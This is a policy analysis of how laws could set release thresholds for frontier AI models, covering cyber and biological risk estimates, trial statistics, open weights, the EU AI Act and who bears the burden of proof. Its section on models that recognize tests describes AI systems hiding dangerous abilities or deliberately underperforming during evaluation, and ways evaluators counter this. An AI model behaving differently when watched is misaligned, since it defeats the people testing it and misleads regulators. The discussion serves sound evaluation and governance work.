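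Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold based on this network. A developer would have to add stronger safeguards if its model could complete all 32 steps within 100 million tokens. If developers had shared this threshold, it would have covered both GPT-5.5, which completed the steps in 2 of 10 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, which did so in 6 of 10. Every earlier model in their comparison failed each time. Under its own framework, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High risk for cyberattacks. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, so it did not require a response to Mythos Preview, the stronger model, although Anthropic chose to restrict it.

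### Thresholds on the speed of progress

Companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, based on how quickly capabilities improve. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold of progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Three months at that pace produces 12 months of extra progress (4 × 3), as much as doubling the pace for a year (1 × 12).

They tried it on Mythos Preview using a combined index of benchmark scores. Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 points in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year. That was roughly 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16.4 points a year, so the model did not cross the threshold. They fix the trend to an earlier period because a trend updated every year would rise with progress, and a steady acceleration might never count as a break.

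The calculation assumes that each point on the index represents the same amount of capability. A thermometer has this property of equal units, but *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of capability does. A rise from 145 to 161 might represent more or less real improvement than a 16-point rise lower on the scale. If so, the ratio of 2.7 partly reflects how the index was built, as would a ratio of five.

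Anthropic's threshold, which is met if AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress, has another weakness as a legal trigger. In November 2026 the company told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected of future models. A day earlier it had reported, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 had not. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true because one concerns the company's direction and the other a single model. But a regulator can't test an expectation, or tell from a finding about a company which model to hold back. This kind of threshold is better suited to rules on what a developer does with models internally.

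### Calculating expected harm

To turn capabilities into a risk threshold, someone has to estimate how much harm they would cause. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that most AI standards for risk management predate general-purpose models and that there is no stable scientific consensus to replace them. Anterola and colleagues offer one of the more explicit methods. For each kind of attack, they calculate the expected harm per year:

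*expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success*

They do this once with the model and once without it, subtract the second result from the first, and add up the differences across all kinds of attack. They then multiply the total by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a public hosted service and can be higher for open weights.

In their cybercrime example, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year to take over large companies' networks for ransom, half succeed, and each success costs $4 million. The yearly harm without AI is 50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million, or $100 billion. They assume that a model like Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts, 60% of which would succeed, as in the simulated network. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion.

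The added harm for a public hosted service totals $67.9 billion a year across ten kinds of attack. The exposure factors determine the totals for other forms of release.

| Form of release | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public hosted service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Hosted service with strong safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion |
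| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | Almost 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The reference point is $1 billion, taken from the American definition of catastrophic risk. To get below it, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of its level under public access.

The 1.5% target is demanding. Exposure depends on how many attackers get in, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can work, how often monitoring misses them, and whether the weights leak. Suppose 5% of would-be attackers pass the identity checks, keep the model's full ability, work at half speed and escape detection half the time. Exposure is then 0.05 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25%. Leaks that add half a percentage point would bring the total to 1.75%, which is above the target. Evaluators could measure some of these quantities, for example by trying to open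 accounts under false identities, so the 1.5% is useful as a target for audits.

### How far to trust the $67.9 billion

Anterola and colleagues warn that nobody should base a release decision on their figures, and their caveats are serious:

- They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, but the plausible range is $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that they would add up to $500 billion.
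- The exposure factors are their own assumptions, without a cited source.
- They assume that AI gives no help to defenders. About 73% of the total comes from phishing, common malware and similar attacks, where they think defenders already use AI well. If defenders prevented three-quarters of that part, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.
- The 60% success rate comes from a simulation. A second estimate, which multiplies the chances of success at each stage of an attack, gives only 8.4%.
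- The $67.9 billion is spread over millions of incidents in a year, whereas the $1 billion in the statutes refers to a single incident.

They consider one conclusion firm, that public access adds more than $1 billion across the whole range of cybercrime estimates. At the low end, it adds $13.6 billion.

By the same calculation, even a model that never completes the simulated attack would add about $49.9 billion a year in damage, mostly through phishing and other simple crimes. A limit of $1 billion would therefore block public access to models well behind the frontier. Either the limit is far too strict for a yearly total or the assumptions about simple crimes are too pessimistic.

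The calculation may also leave out the model's help to criminals who would have attacked anyway, because it counts only the additional attempts. If the model also raised the success rate of the original 50,000 ransom attempts from 50% to 60%, the added harm from that kind of attack would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

No one could check afterward whether a model had caused $1 billion in harm, because the highest and lowest estimates for all cybercrime differ by $900 billion. This kind of risk threshold can guide the choice of capability tests, as Koessler and colleagues recommended, but two honest experts could easily disagree about whether the same model exceeds it.

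The formula partly applies to chatbots and minors. The number of attempts becomes the number of conversations with young people in crisis, which companies can estimate. The chance of success becomes the share of those conversations in which the chatbot responds dangerously, which testers can measure. Nobody knows how much harm each dangerous response causes, so a legal threshold for minors would have to be based on the rate of dangerous responses.

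### Why biology has no number yet

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues would measure harm in casualties instead of dollars, but they could not fill in the formula. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that the number of attempts is effectively zero. Nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the harm is hypothetical. Researchers can eventually use breach reports to correct a wrong estimate about cybercrime, but they have no equivalent record for biological attacks.

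Each of the available studies has a limitation. RAND's study scored whole attack plans without estimating each stage. Anthropic's trials come closer to covering a whole attack, but outsiders can't repeat them. The best published estimates for each stage came from experts who followed a structured procedure, but they cover cyberattacks rather than biological attacks.

The paper therefore describes what a biological threshold should look like once the evidence exists. Experts would estimate how much a model improves an attacker's chances at each stage and give a range for each estimate. A computer would pick a value from each range, multiply the values to get an overall improvement, and repeat this thousands of times. The threshold would be met if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a ratio set in advance, such as a doubling of the chance of success. The improvement would also have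 to be concentrated at the stages that now stop most attackers, which are acquiring materials, preparing a usable weapon and delivering it, so better planning alone would not be enough.

Using the 90th percentile makes this rule cautious, because the threshold can be met when only a tenth of the simulations show a doubling, even if most show a smaller effect. If a drafter wrote "in 90% of simulations" by mistake, the rule would be far weaker.

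The doubling is hard to estimate. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at each of the three difficult stages. Raising each chance to 12.6% would double the overall chance, because 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is about 2. Raising each to 12% would increase it by only 73%. Experts would have to distinguish a 12% chance from a 12.6% chance for attacks that nobody has observed, so their estimates would probably span wide ranges, and the choice of experts could decide the outcome.

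A ratio also does not show how large the danger is. The chance doubles whether it rises from one in a million to two in a million or from 1% to 2%. A legal version should probably add a minimum chance of success, although experts would disagree about that number too.

Anterola and colleagues designed the threshold around mass-casualty attacks, so it could miss some attacks that would kill more than 50 people and meet the American definition. They report that a consortium formed in connection with the EU's AI Act is working on the missing estimates.

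### How many trials a rule needs

Even a good test gives an uncertain answer, because a model can succeed in one attempt and fail in the next. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of 10 attempts on the simulated network, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56% for its true success rate.

Anterola and colleagues' proposed threshold for that network is met when the lower end of the interval is above zero. A single success is enough to meet it, although they chose this wording so that the result would not depend on one lucky attempt. If the true success rate were exactly zero, even one success would be impossible, so any success puts the lower end above zero. The lower end is about 0.25% with one success in 10 attempts and about 0.0025% with one in 1,000.

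The number of attempts then becomes the real threshold. Take a model that succeeds 1% of the time:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

A developer that ran 10 attempts would probably find the model below the threshold, while a regulator that ran 300 on the same model would almost certainly find it above. The law or the regulator must therefore fix the number of attempts in advance, as the paper recommends. Either could also require the lower end to exceed a more meaningful level. If that level were 5%, a model would need at least three successes in 10 attempts to cross the threshold. Mythos Preview would then cross it, but GPT-5.5 would not.

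Tests of chatbots for minors have the opposite problem, because the tester wants to show that a failure is rare. If a chatbot fails on average once in 1,000 conversations, the chance that it gets through *n* conversations without failing is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. This drops below 5% at 2,995 conversations, so a company needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure to claim a rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. With one failure, it needs about 4,700, and with two, about 6,300.

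The conversations also have to be different enough to count separately. If a tester sends 100 messages and makes 30 trivial changes to each, the tester may learn little more from the 3,000 results than from the original 100 messages. The confidence applies only to the kinds of conversation in the test, so a chatbot that passes a test that uses direct statements about suicide may still fail with indirect ones.

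A developer could also repeat a test until its model passes. Suppose the rule requires 300 conversations without a failure. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing, but if its developer makes 20 attempts, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Developers should have to register each test beforehand and report every result.

Which end of the interval a rule uses determines who benefits from uncertainty. If a trigger applies only when the lower end is above the limit, a developer can avoid it by running few trials, because the interval will be wide. If release requires the upper end to be below the limit, the developer has to run enough trials to show that the rate is that low. After 100 conversations without a failure, for example, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. The second rule is fairer for a chatbot, since test conversations are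 cheap and the company can run thousands. It would be much harsher for biology, where trials with human participants are slow and their intervals are wide.

### Models that recognize a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use. Recent safety reports from developers describe models that increasingly notice when they are being tested. Such a model might look safer than it is because it hides a dangerous ability or takes unusual care with someone it believes is a tester posing as a teenager.

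More trials do not solve this. Suppose a chatbot recognizes 90% of its test conversations as tests and never fails in those. A company that ran 3,000 conversations without a failure would have only 300 informative ones, so it could claim a failure rate below 1%, not below 0.1%. The company might not know that the chatbot had recognized the tests.

Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognize as tests by basing them on real conversations, with the users' consent and identifying details removed. After release, they can compare the results with a sample of actual use. For dangerous abilities, they can train a copy of the model to do its best on the task, which makes deliberate underperformance harder. An outside evaluator with an ordinary account could not do this, because it requires access to the weights or to the developer's training service.

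Keeping the test questions secret also helps, because published questions can end up in the training data of later models. But if only the developer knows the questions, nobody else can verify the score. A regulator could publish the method and a few sample questions, keep the rest private and replace them regularly. It would then have to test the same models on both the old and new questions for a while, because otherwise a change in the score might come from the questions instead of the model.

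## Open weights and marginal risk

A limit based on dangerous abilities would be hardest on developers who publish their weights, because they can't offset those abilities with monitoring or identity checks. Many of them consider such a limit a ban on open models. They also argue that it would be pointless if similar weights are already public or soon will be.

### The case for open weights

In July 2026, while the US government was considering a ban on Chinese models, a group of companies published a statement against "premature restrictions" on open weights (Chow 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). The first 25 signers included chipmakers, server vendors, cloud companies and venture funds, and none sold access to a closed frontier model, according to *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James 2026). The list soon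 grew to 32 and included Meta, OpenAI, Mozilla, the startup investor Y Combinator and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (Xinhua 2026, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*).

Many signers profit when open models spread, since customers who run their own models need chips and servers. But academics have made much of the same case. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) was written mainly by university researchers, with co-authors at Hugging Face, Meta, Mozilla AI and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own models.

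One argument for open weights is that they let outside researchers study how a model works inside and repeat an experiment years later. Companies regularly retire closed models, which makes experiments on them impossible to repeat, and the companies' filters can block legitimate research, such as simulations of how people behave online. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that open models should be safer because more people can examine them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

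Weights alone allow only part of this scrutiny. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the formal definition of open source AI requires. Outsiders can test such a model for dangerous abilities but can't check what data it was trained on. A developer could also give the weights to vetted researchers without publishing them, but it would then decide who gets to scrutinize its model.

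The other arguments concern competition and control. Open models are cheaper, and a company that depends on a single closed provider has no alternative if the provider raises prices or withdraws the model. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone. Mozilla describes East African farmers who use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a signal, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. These benefits are substantial, but most of them don't require a frontier model.

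### Whether a threshold is a ban

Kapoor and colleagues write that duties to answer for how others use a model are "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible" for open developers to meet, because they can't monitor or prohibit what other people do with the weights. If a law required developers to guarantee that nobody would misuse their models, no open developer could comply.

The case against open release rests on the same lack of control, because the developer can't recall the weights or keep their safeguards in place. The July statement itself accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks." For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues assumed that open release would double the harm a model adds.

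But a threshold can avoid requiring a guarantee if it depends on what the model can do without its safeguards, which the developer can test before release. If the model could guide a novice through making a virus, the developer could not release it openly but could still host it with safeguards. A model that can't help with a pathogen would pass, whatever people later did with it.

It would still treat open developers more strictly, because the same model might pass as a hosted service but fail as a download. This is fair only if the hosted service's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are safer without checking their safeguards, so a regulator should test them before counting them in a hosted model's favor.

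### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer that wants to publish weights can also try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model by leaving text on that subject out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them without text on sensitive topics. The filtered models knew much less about those topics, did about as well on unrelated tasks, and resisted considerable further training meant to restore the knowledge. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

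In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot tried something similar on a model about 400 times as large, this time to limit its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed security-related material from the model's training but kept general coding tasks. To measure the effect, it also trained a version with that material left in. Both versions had three attempts to turn each of a set of recently disclosed flaws, in software such as the Linux kernel, into a working attack, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The scores below come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

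| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over Kimi K3. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, but anyone can now download a model that solves four in five of these tasks.

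The removal probably had little effect because hacking depends so much on ordinary programming skill. Maier explains that the model's hacking ability rose as Moonshot scaled up training, without anyone trying to teach it to attack. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, so the removal presumably left in place whatever Kimi K3 had already learned.

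Removing training data may work better for biology, where an attacker depends more on specific facts and less on skills that every customer wants. But vaccine researchers need some of the same facts, and a model with a search tool can look up part of what it never learned. A legal threshold should therefore be based on what the finished model can do with the tools an attacker would have, and developers should get no automatic credit for removing data.

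### What marginal risk means

Moonshot defended the release by saying that it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)), and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing tools and models already make possible. If a model explains a laboratory step no better than a textbook does, its marginal risk for that step is about zero.

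Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into six questions:

1. Who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how?
2. How large is the risk without open models?
3. What defenses exist already?
4. What evidence is there that open models add to the risk?
5. How easily could defenders adapt to the added risk?
6. What does the analysis assume, and how uncertain is it?

They applied the questions to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left some questions partly or wholly unanswered. In their own examples, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automatically finding software flaws but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models made such pictures far easier for non-experts to produce. The test can therefore count against open models as well as for them. They acknowledged that it does not weigh risks against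 benefits, so it can't settle a release decision alone.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted a similar test that July. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed weights, other technologies, or weights that are already widely available. The agency concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled out future ones, and recommended monitoring.

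Both documents are now useful mainly for their method. NTIA wrote that no model at the time gave more help with biological and similar weapons than the internet did. By June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

### When each release is compared with the last

NTIA's third condition has a serious weakness as a legal test, because every release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with today's tools, and the law blocks any open release that raises that chance by more than 20% relative to the best weights already available. If five developers then publish models in turn, and each model raises the chance by 15% over the one before, the law blocks none of them, yet the attacker's chance doubles to about 2%.

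| Release | Attacker's chance of success | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the original tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.15% | 15% | 15% |
| Second | 1.32% | 15% | 32% |
| Third | 1.52% | 15% | 52% |
| Fourth | 1.75% | 15% | 75% |
| Fifth | 2.01% | 15% | 101% |

Every release passes, but the attacker's chance of success has doubled. A law that compared each model with the original tools would have blocked the second model.

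The baseline for cyberattacks is already rising quickly. In government tests on a simulated network, GLM-5.2, the most capable open model for cyberattacks as of June 2026, reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, released in July, reached step 17 (TechInformed). A new open model that reached step 18 would look like a small advance on Kimi K3 but a large one on GLM-5.2.

A moving baseline also rewards the least careful developer. Once one developer releases a model with a dangerous ability, every other developer can match it and claim to add no risk. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's framework already uses marginal risk to take other developers' behavior into account, and they warn more generally that weak thresholds at one company put pressure on the rest.

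Another problem with Moonshot's version of the test is that it compares open weights with closed models, whose providers can cut off an attacker. Providers can't do this once a model has been downloaded, so an open model with the same ability adds risk even if it comes out three months after the closed one.

Defenders of the marginal test can fairly reply that blocking the fifth model in the table would only keep the attacker's chance at 1.75% instead of 2.01%, while the public would lose everything useful about that model. The chance would not return to 1%, because the fourth model is already public. If a new model adds nothing to the attacker's chance, blocking it is a waste. Even so, NTIA cautioned that its approach "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" when equally unsafe ones exist.

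A fixed baseline can accommodate both points. The law would name a date and compare every model with what people could do using the tools available then, much as OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools of 2021. This comparison would determine whether a model met the trigger. If equivalent weights were already public, that would affect only what happened after the trigger was met, and the developer would have to demonstrate the equivalence on the same test. The regulator could then allow the fifth model but would have to record that the total risk had doubled.

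A fixed baseline goes out of date as defenses improve. A model's ability to exploit a flaw is no longer dangerous once everyone has repaired that flaw, and a new vaccine could make some pathogens less of a threat. The regulator should be able to reset the baseline, but only in a published decision that explains why the higher level of risk is acceptable. Otherwise the total risk could rise without anyone deciding to accept it.

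### Comparable weights from abroad

Even a well-designed national limit might achieve little if a foreign developer publishes similar weights soon afterward. Researchers estimate the delay by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score.

- **General ability.** Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on December 3. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.
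- **Cyberattacks.** The open model GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months behind, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- **The trend.** The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

These estimates may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are less likely to end up in training data. None of the estimates measures how much models help with making biological weapons, where the gap could be longer or shorter.

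The objection is strong against a limit on American open models that trail the Chinese ones. When Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on the same index, had already been available to download for 27 days. Blocking Ergo because of its general ability would have denied attackers almost nothing. A regulator should still compare the two models on the specific danger, since a model that is better at coding may be worse at virology.

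The objection is much weaker against a limit on publishing the weights of a frontier model. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so no open model could replace it. If the current gap held, keeping such weights closed would deny attackers that level of ability for roughly three to seven months, which would make the limit worth having if defenders used the time.

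A limit on a hosted model could also slow the foreign models that follow it. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable (The Decoder). If that is true, foreign developers catch up so quickly partly because they can use American models.

Foreign developers and governments may also impose limits. Besides Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material, China proposed export controls in October that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne. The proposal is still a draft. A country that wants to limit open weights for biology would need similar cooperation from abroad.

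If cooperation fails, governments can still use the gap between closed and open models as a warning. NTIA suggested treating closed models as a leading indicator, because open ones are likely to show similar abilities within months or years. A government that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model could start preparing several months before an open model with that ability is available for download.

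Banning Americans from downloading foreign weights would be a poor substitute. Nearly 200 startup founders told President Trump in July that a ban would not stop Chinese models from spreading and would make American startups less competitive (环球网's *致信总统表达立场，坚持要用中国模型，美初创企业反对搞涉中国AI禁令* (2026), a Chinese news report). The founders have an interest in opposing a ban because they depend on cheap Chinese models, but they are right that it would mainly restrict people who obey the law. As of October, the government had not imposed one. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases.

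### Open models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act exempts open models from some duties, unless the models pose systemic risk. A provider that publishes its weights under a free and open-source license can skip the technical documentation that other providers must keep. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must evaluate it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. Some of these duties fit open models badly. A provider can't report incidents it doesn't know about, and protecting the weights against theft achieves little once they are public.

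The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn or recalled is also of little use once the model's weights are published. The Commission may be able to act earlier, because a provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's compute threshold, and the provider can learn this well before training ends.

The Act also does little about people who modify open models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if they use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>, but a person could remove the safeguards with far less.

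### Companion apps built on open weights

The open models most relevant to harm to minors are small and often old. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on a good phone. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than 1% of the American compute threshold. It also falls outside NTIA's 2024 review, which excluded models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

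Anyone can turn an open-weight model into a romantic companion without telling the model's developer, who cannot add an age check or correct a bad answer about suicide. If the app's maker hosts the model, a regulator can hold the maker responsible, as laws on companion chatbots already do. If the whole app runs on a teenager's phone, the conversations may never reach a company that could notice a crisis, although hospitals value open models for this same privacy. App stores could still check ages before a download, but teenagers can also get software elsewhere.

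Limiting the release of every small model would be a huge restriction for little benefit, since many are already public. Kapoor and colleagues suggest a more practical approach for sexual images. They consider it generally infeasible to stop the spread of image models that run on a phone, but feasible and justified to crack down on versions tailored to making such images. Similarly, a law could require hosting platforms to remove companion models tailored for sexual roleplay with minors, while leaving the general models they came from available.

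## Who decides, on what proof, and within which constitutional limits

Tests of dangerous abilities are often inconclusive, so a law has to settle in advance what happens when they are. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence could support either side. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. In the United States, the Constitution also limits such laws, because a chatbot's words, and perhaps even a model's weights, may count as speech.

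### Four ways to decide

| Arrangement | Who has to prove what | How long it takes | Which mistake it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act | The developer, that the model merits approval | As long as the regulator needs | Holding back a safe model |
| An agency's emergency order, as in the July FRONTIER Act | The agency, that the danger is real, though at first it judges its own evidence | Immediate effect, with a hearing decision within about 40 days | Holding back a safe model, at least for the first weeks |
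| A court order that the agency requests, as in Anthropic's draft | The agency, to a judge | Days for a temporary order, weeks or months for a full one | Releasing a dangerous model |
| The developer's own decision, which auditors check | Nobody, before release | No wait, but the audit may come months later | Releasing a dangerous model |

An American company has to show in controlled trials that its drug is safe and effective before the Food and Drug Administration will approve it, and the agency aims to finish a standard review in 10 months. Rivals would probably overtake a frontier model in that time. But patients in trials can take a drug before it is approved, and vetted customers could similarly use a model while a regulator examined it.

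An emergency order is much faster because, under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, it takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to rule. The Secretary must show "adequate evidence," which the bill does not define, and may choose the officer who runs the hearing. During those first 40 days, the government both bears the burden of proof and decides whether it has met it. With narrow exceptions, no court can intervene until the Secretary issues a final order. A judge can then overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

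A court would be more neutral and could still act quickly. Federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order within hours, before hearing the other side. The order can last up to 14 days and be extended once. A statute could let the agency request such an order on preliminary evidence and require stronger evidence to keep it in place.

Product recalls can take years when the agency has to prove its case first. The Consumer Product Safety Commission must hold a formal hearing before it orders a recall, so it usually negotiates one instead. When Zen Magnets, which sold small, powerful magnets that children could swallow, refused to cooperate, the commission started a case in 2012 and did not issue its order until 2017. The commission can go straight to court over an imminent hazard, but its ordinary procedure would be too slow for a model that could help start an epidemic.

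When the developer decides whether to release a model, it has the most information about the model but also the most to gain from releasing it. Auditors can correct for this conflict of interest only if they review the model in time. The July bill would require audit reports at least every six months, so an auditor might not report on a model until people had used it for half a year.

### What each mistake costs

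How much proof to demand depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that blocking a safe model for 90 days costs $5 billion in lost benefits, and that releasing a dangerous model has a one-in-ten chance of contributing to an epidemic that costs $950 billion. Releasing a dangerous model then costs $95 billion on average.

If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected cost of a mistaken block is (1 − *p*) × $5 billion, and the expected cost of a mistaken release is *p* × $95 billion. These are equal when

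*p* = 5 ÷ (5 + 95) = 5%

Above 5%, blocking is the better choice.

| Probability that the model is dangerous | Expected cost of blocking | Expected cost of releasing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4.95 billion | $0.95 billion |
| 5% | $4.75 billion | $4.75 billion |
| 20% | $4 billion | $19 billion |
| 50% | $2.5 billion | $47.5 billion |

The plaintiff in an ordinary civil lawsuit has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true, a probability above 50%. A government that had to meet this standard could not block a model with a 40% chance of being dangerous. It would have to accept an expected loss of $38 billion from the model's release to avoid an expected loss of $3 billion from blocking it.

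The 5% figure changes with the circumstances. If vetted laboratories kept access and the block cost only $1 billion, blocking would be worthwhile above about 1%. If similar weights were already public and the release added only a tenth of the harm, the figure would rise to about 34%. For a danger to minors with an expected cost of $500 million, blocking a whole general-purpose model would be worthwhile only above 91%. An age limit that cost $50 million would be worthwhile above 9%, so a milder restriction should require less proof.

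The example assumes that the block prevents the harm and that officials can estimate *p*. Nobody can reliably tell a 3% chance from a 7% chance, so an official who is allowed to act at 5% can justify acting against almost any frontier model. A low standard of proof is safer when the law also specifies the test and makes the order expire.

The burden of proof could be divided so that the government must show that a model has a dangerous ability and the developer must show that its safeguards contain that ability. The developer knows its safeguards best, and it would lose if the evidence about them was inconclusive. A developer that releases open weights could rarely meet that burden.

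### Who does the evaluating

The July bill would let the largest developers choose and pay their own licensed auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by demanding less, and thinks that without close regulation, only an uncertain threat of lawsuits would discourage companies from hiring rubber-stamp auditors. The bill would remove most of that threat by making licensed auditors immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proved willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

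The auditor could still lose its license if it missed a serious weakness in a developer's protections. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless auditor could approve weak protections for years before anyone noticed.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo and other economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. An AI regulator could similarly charge developers a fee and assign the auditors itself.

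*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends exploring other ways to pay auditors, as well as waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. It also defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the methods do not exist yet. For a release trigger, auditors need access to at least the unreleased model with its safeguards off. Brundage and colleagues also say that a finding should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, since a change to the model or its software can make an audit misleading within days.

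Government evaluators would avoid the payment problem, but the government would need enough of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that requiring CAISI to assess models before release would be only as effective as the agency's capacity to keep up with them. It also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private auditing industry.

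The effect of understaffing a regulator depends on whether developers need its approval before releasing a model. Suppose they submit 15 models a year and the regulator can evaluate only 10. If approval is required, 10 models will be waiting after two years, and the newest will wait another year. If developers can release a model unless the regulator objects, five models a year will go unexamined.

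According to Bullock, an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. The July text does not mention CAISI. It would make another office the regulator instead and give that office 180 days to write the main rules, but it authorizes no money for the office.

### Vague words, political misuse and trade secrets

Developers complain that they cannot tell from terms like "material" and "imminent" which models they can release. American courts can strike down a law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, especially if it carries criminal penalties. The July bill partly avoids this problem. Its emergency provision would punish a developer for violating an order, not merely for releasing a model that turned out to pose a catastrophic risk. The order would have to describe the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them.

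The uncertainty would still make planning hard, and one clause could make it worse. The Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department had already published methods for making one, so a Secretary who never published methods could skip the assessment. A better law would require published methods before anyone could use the power, except in a real emergency.

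The government's treatment of Anthropic makes the fear of political misuse reasonable. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk during a dispute over its refusal to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Senator Schiff called this a "hostile, dictatorial kind of an act," according to AIChief's *Senate Democrats push to enshrine Anthropic’s AI guardrails on weapons, surveillance*. He has since proposed the MONITOR Act, which would let the government approve or refuse every advanced model.

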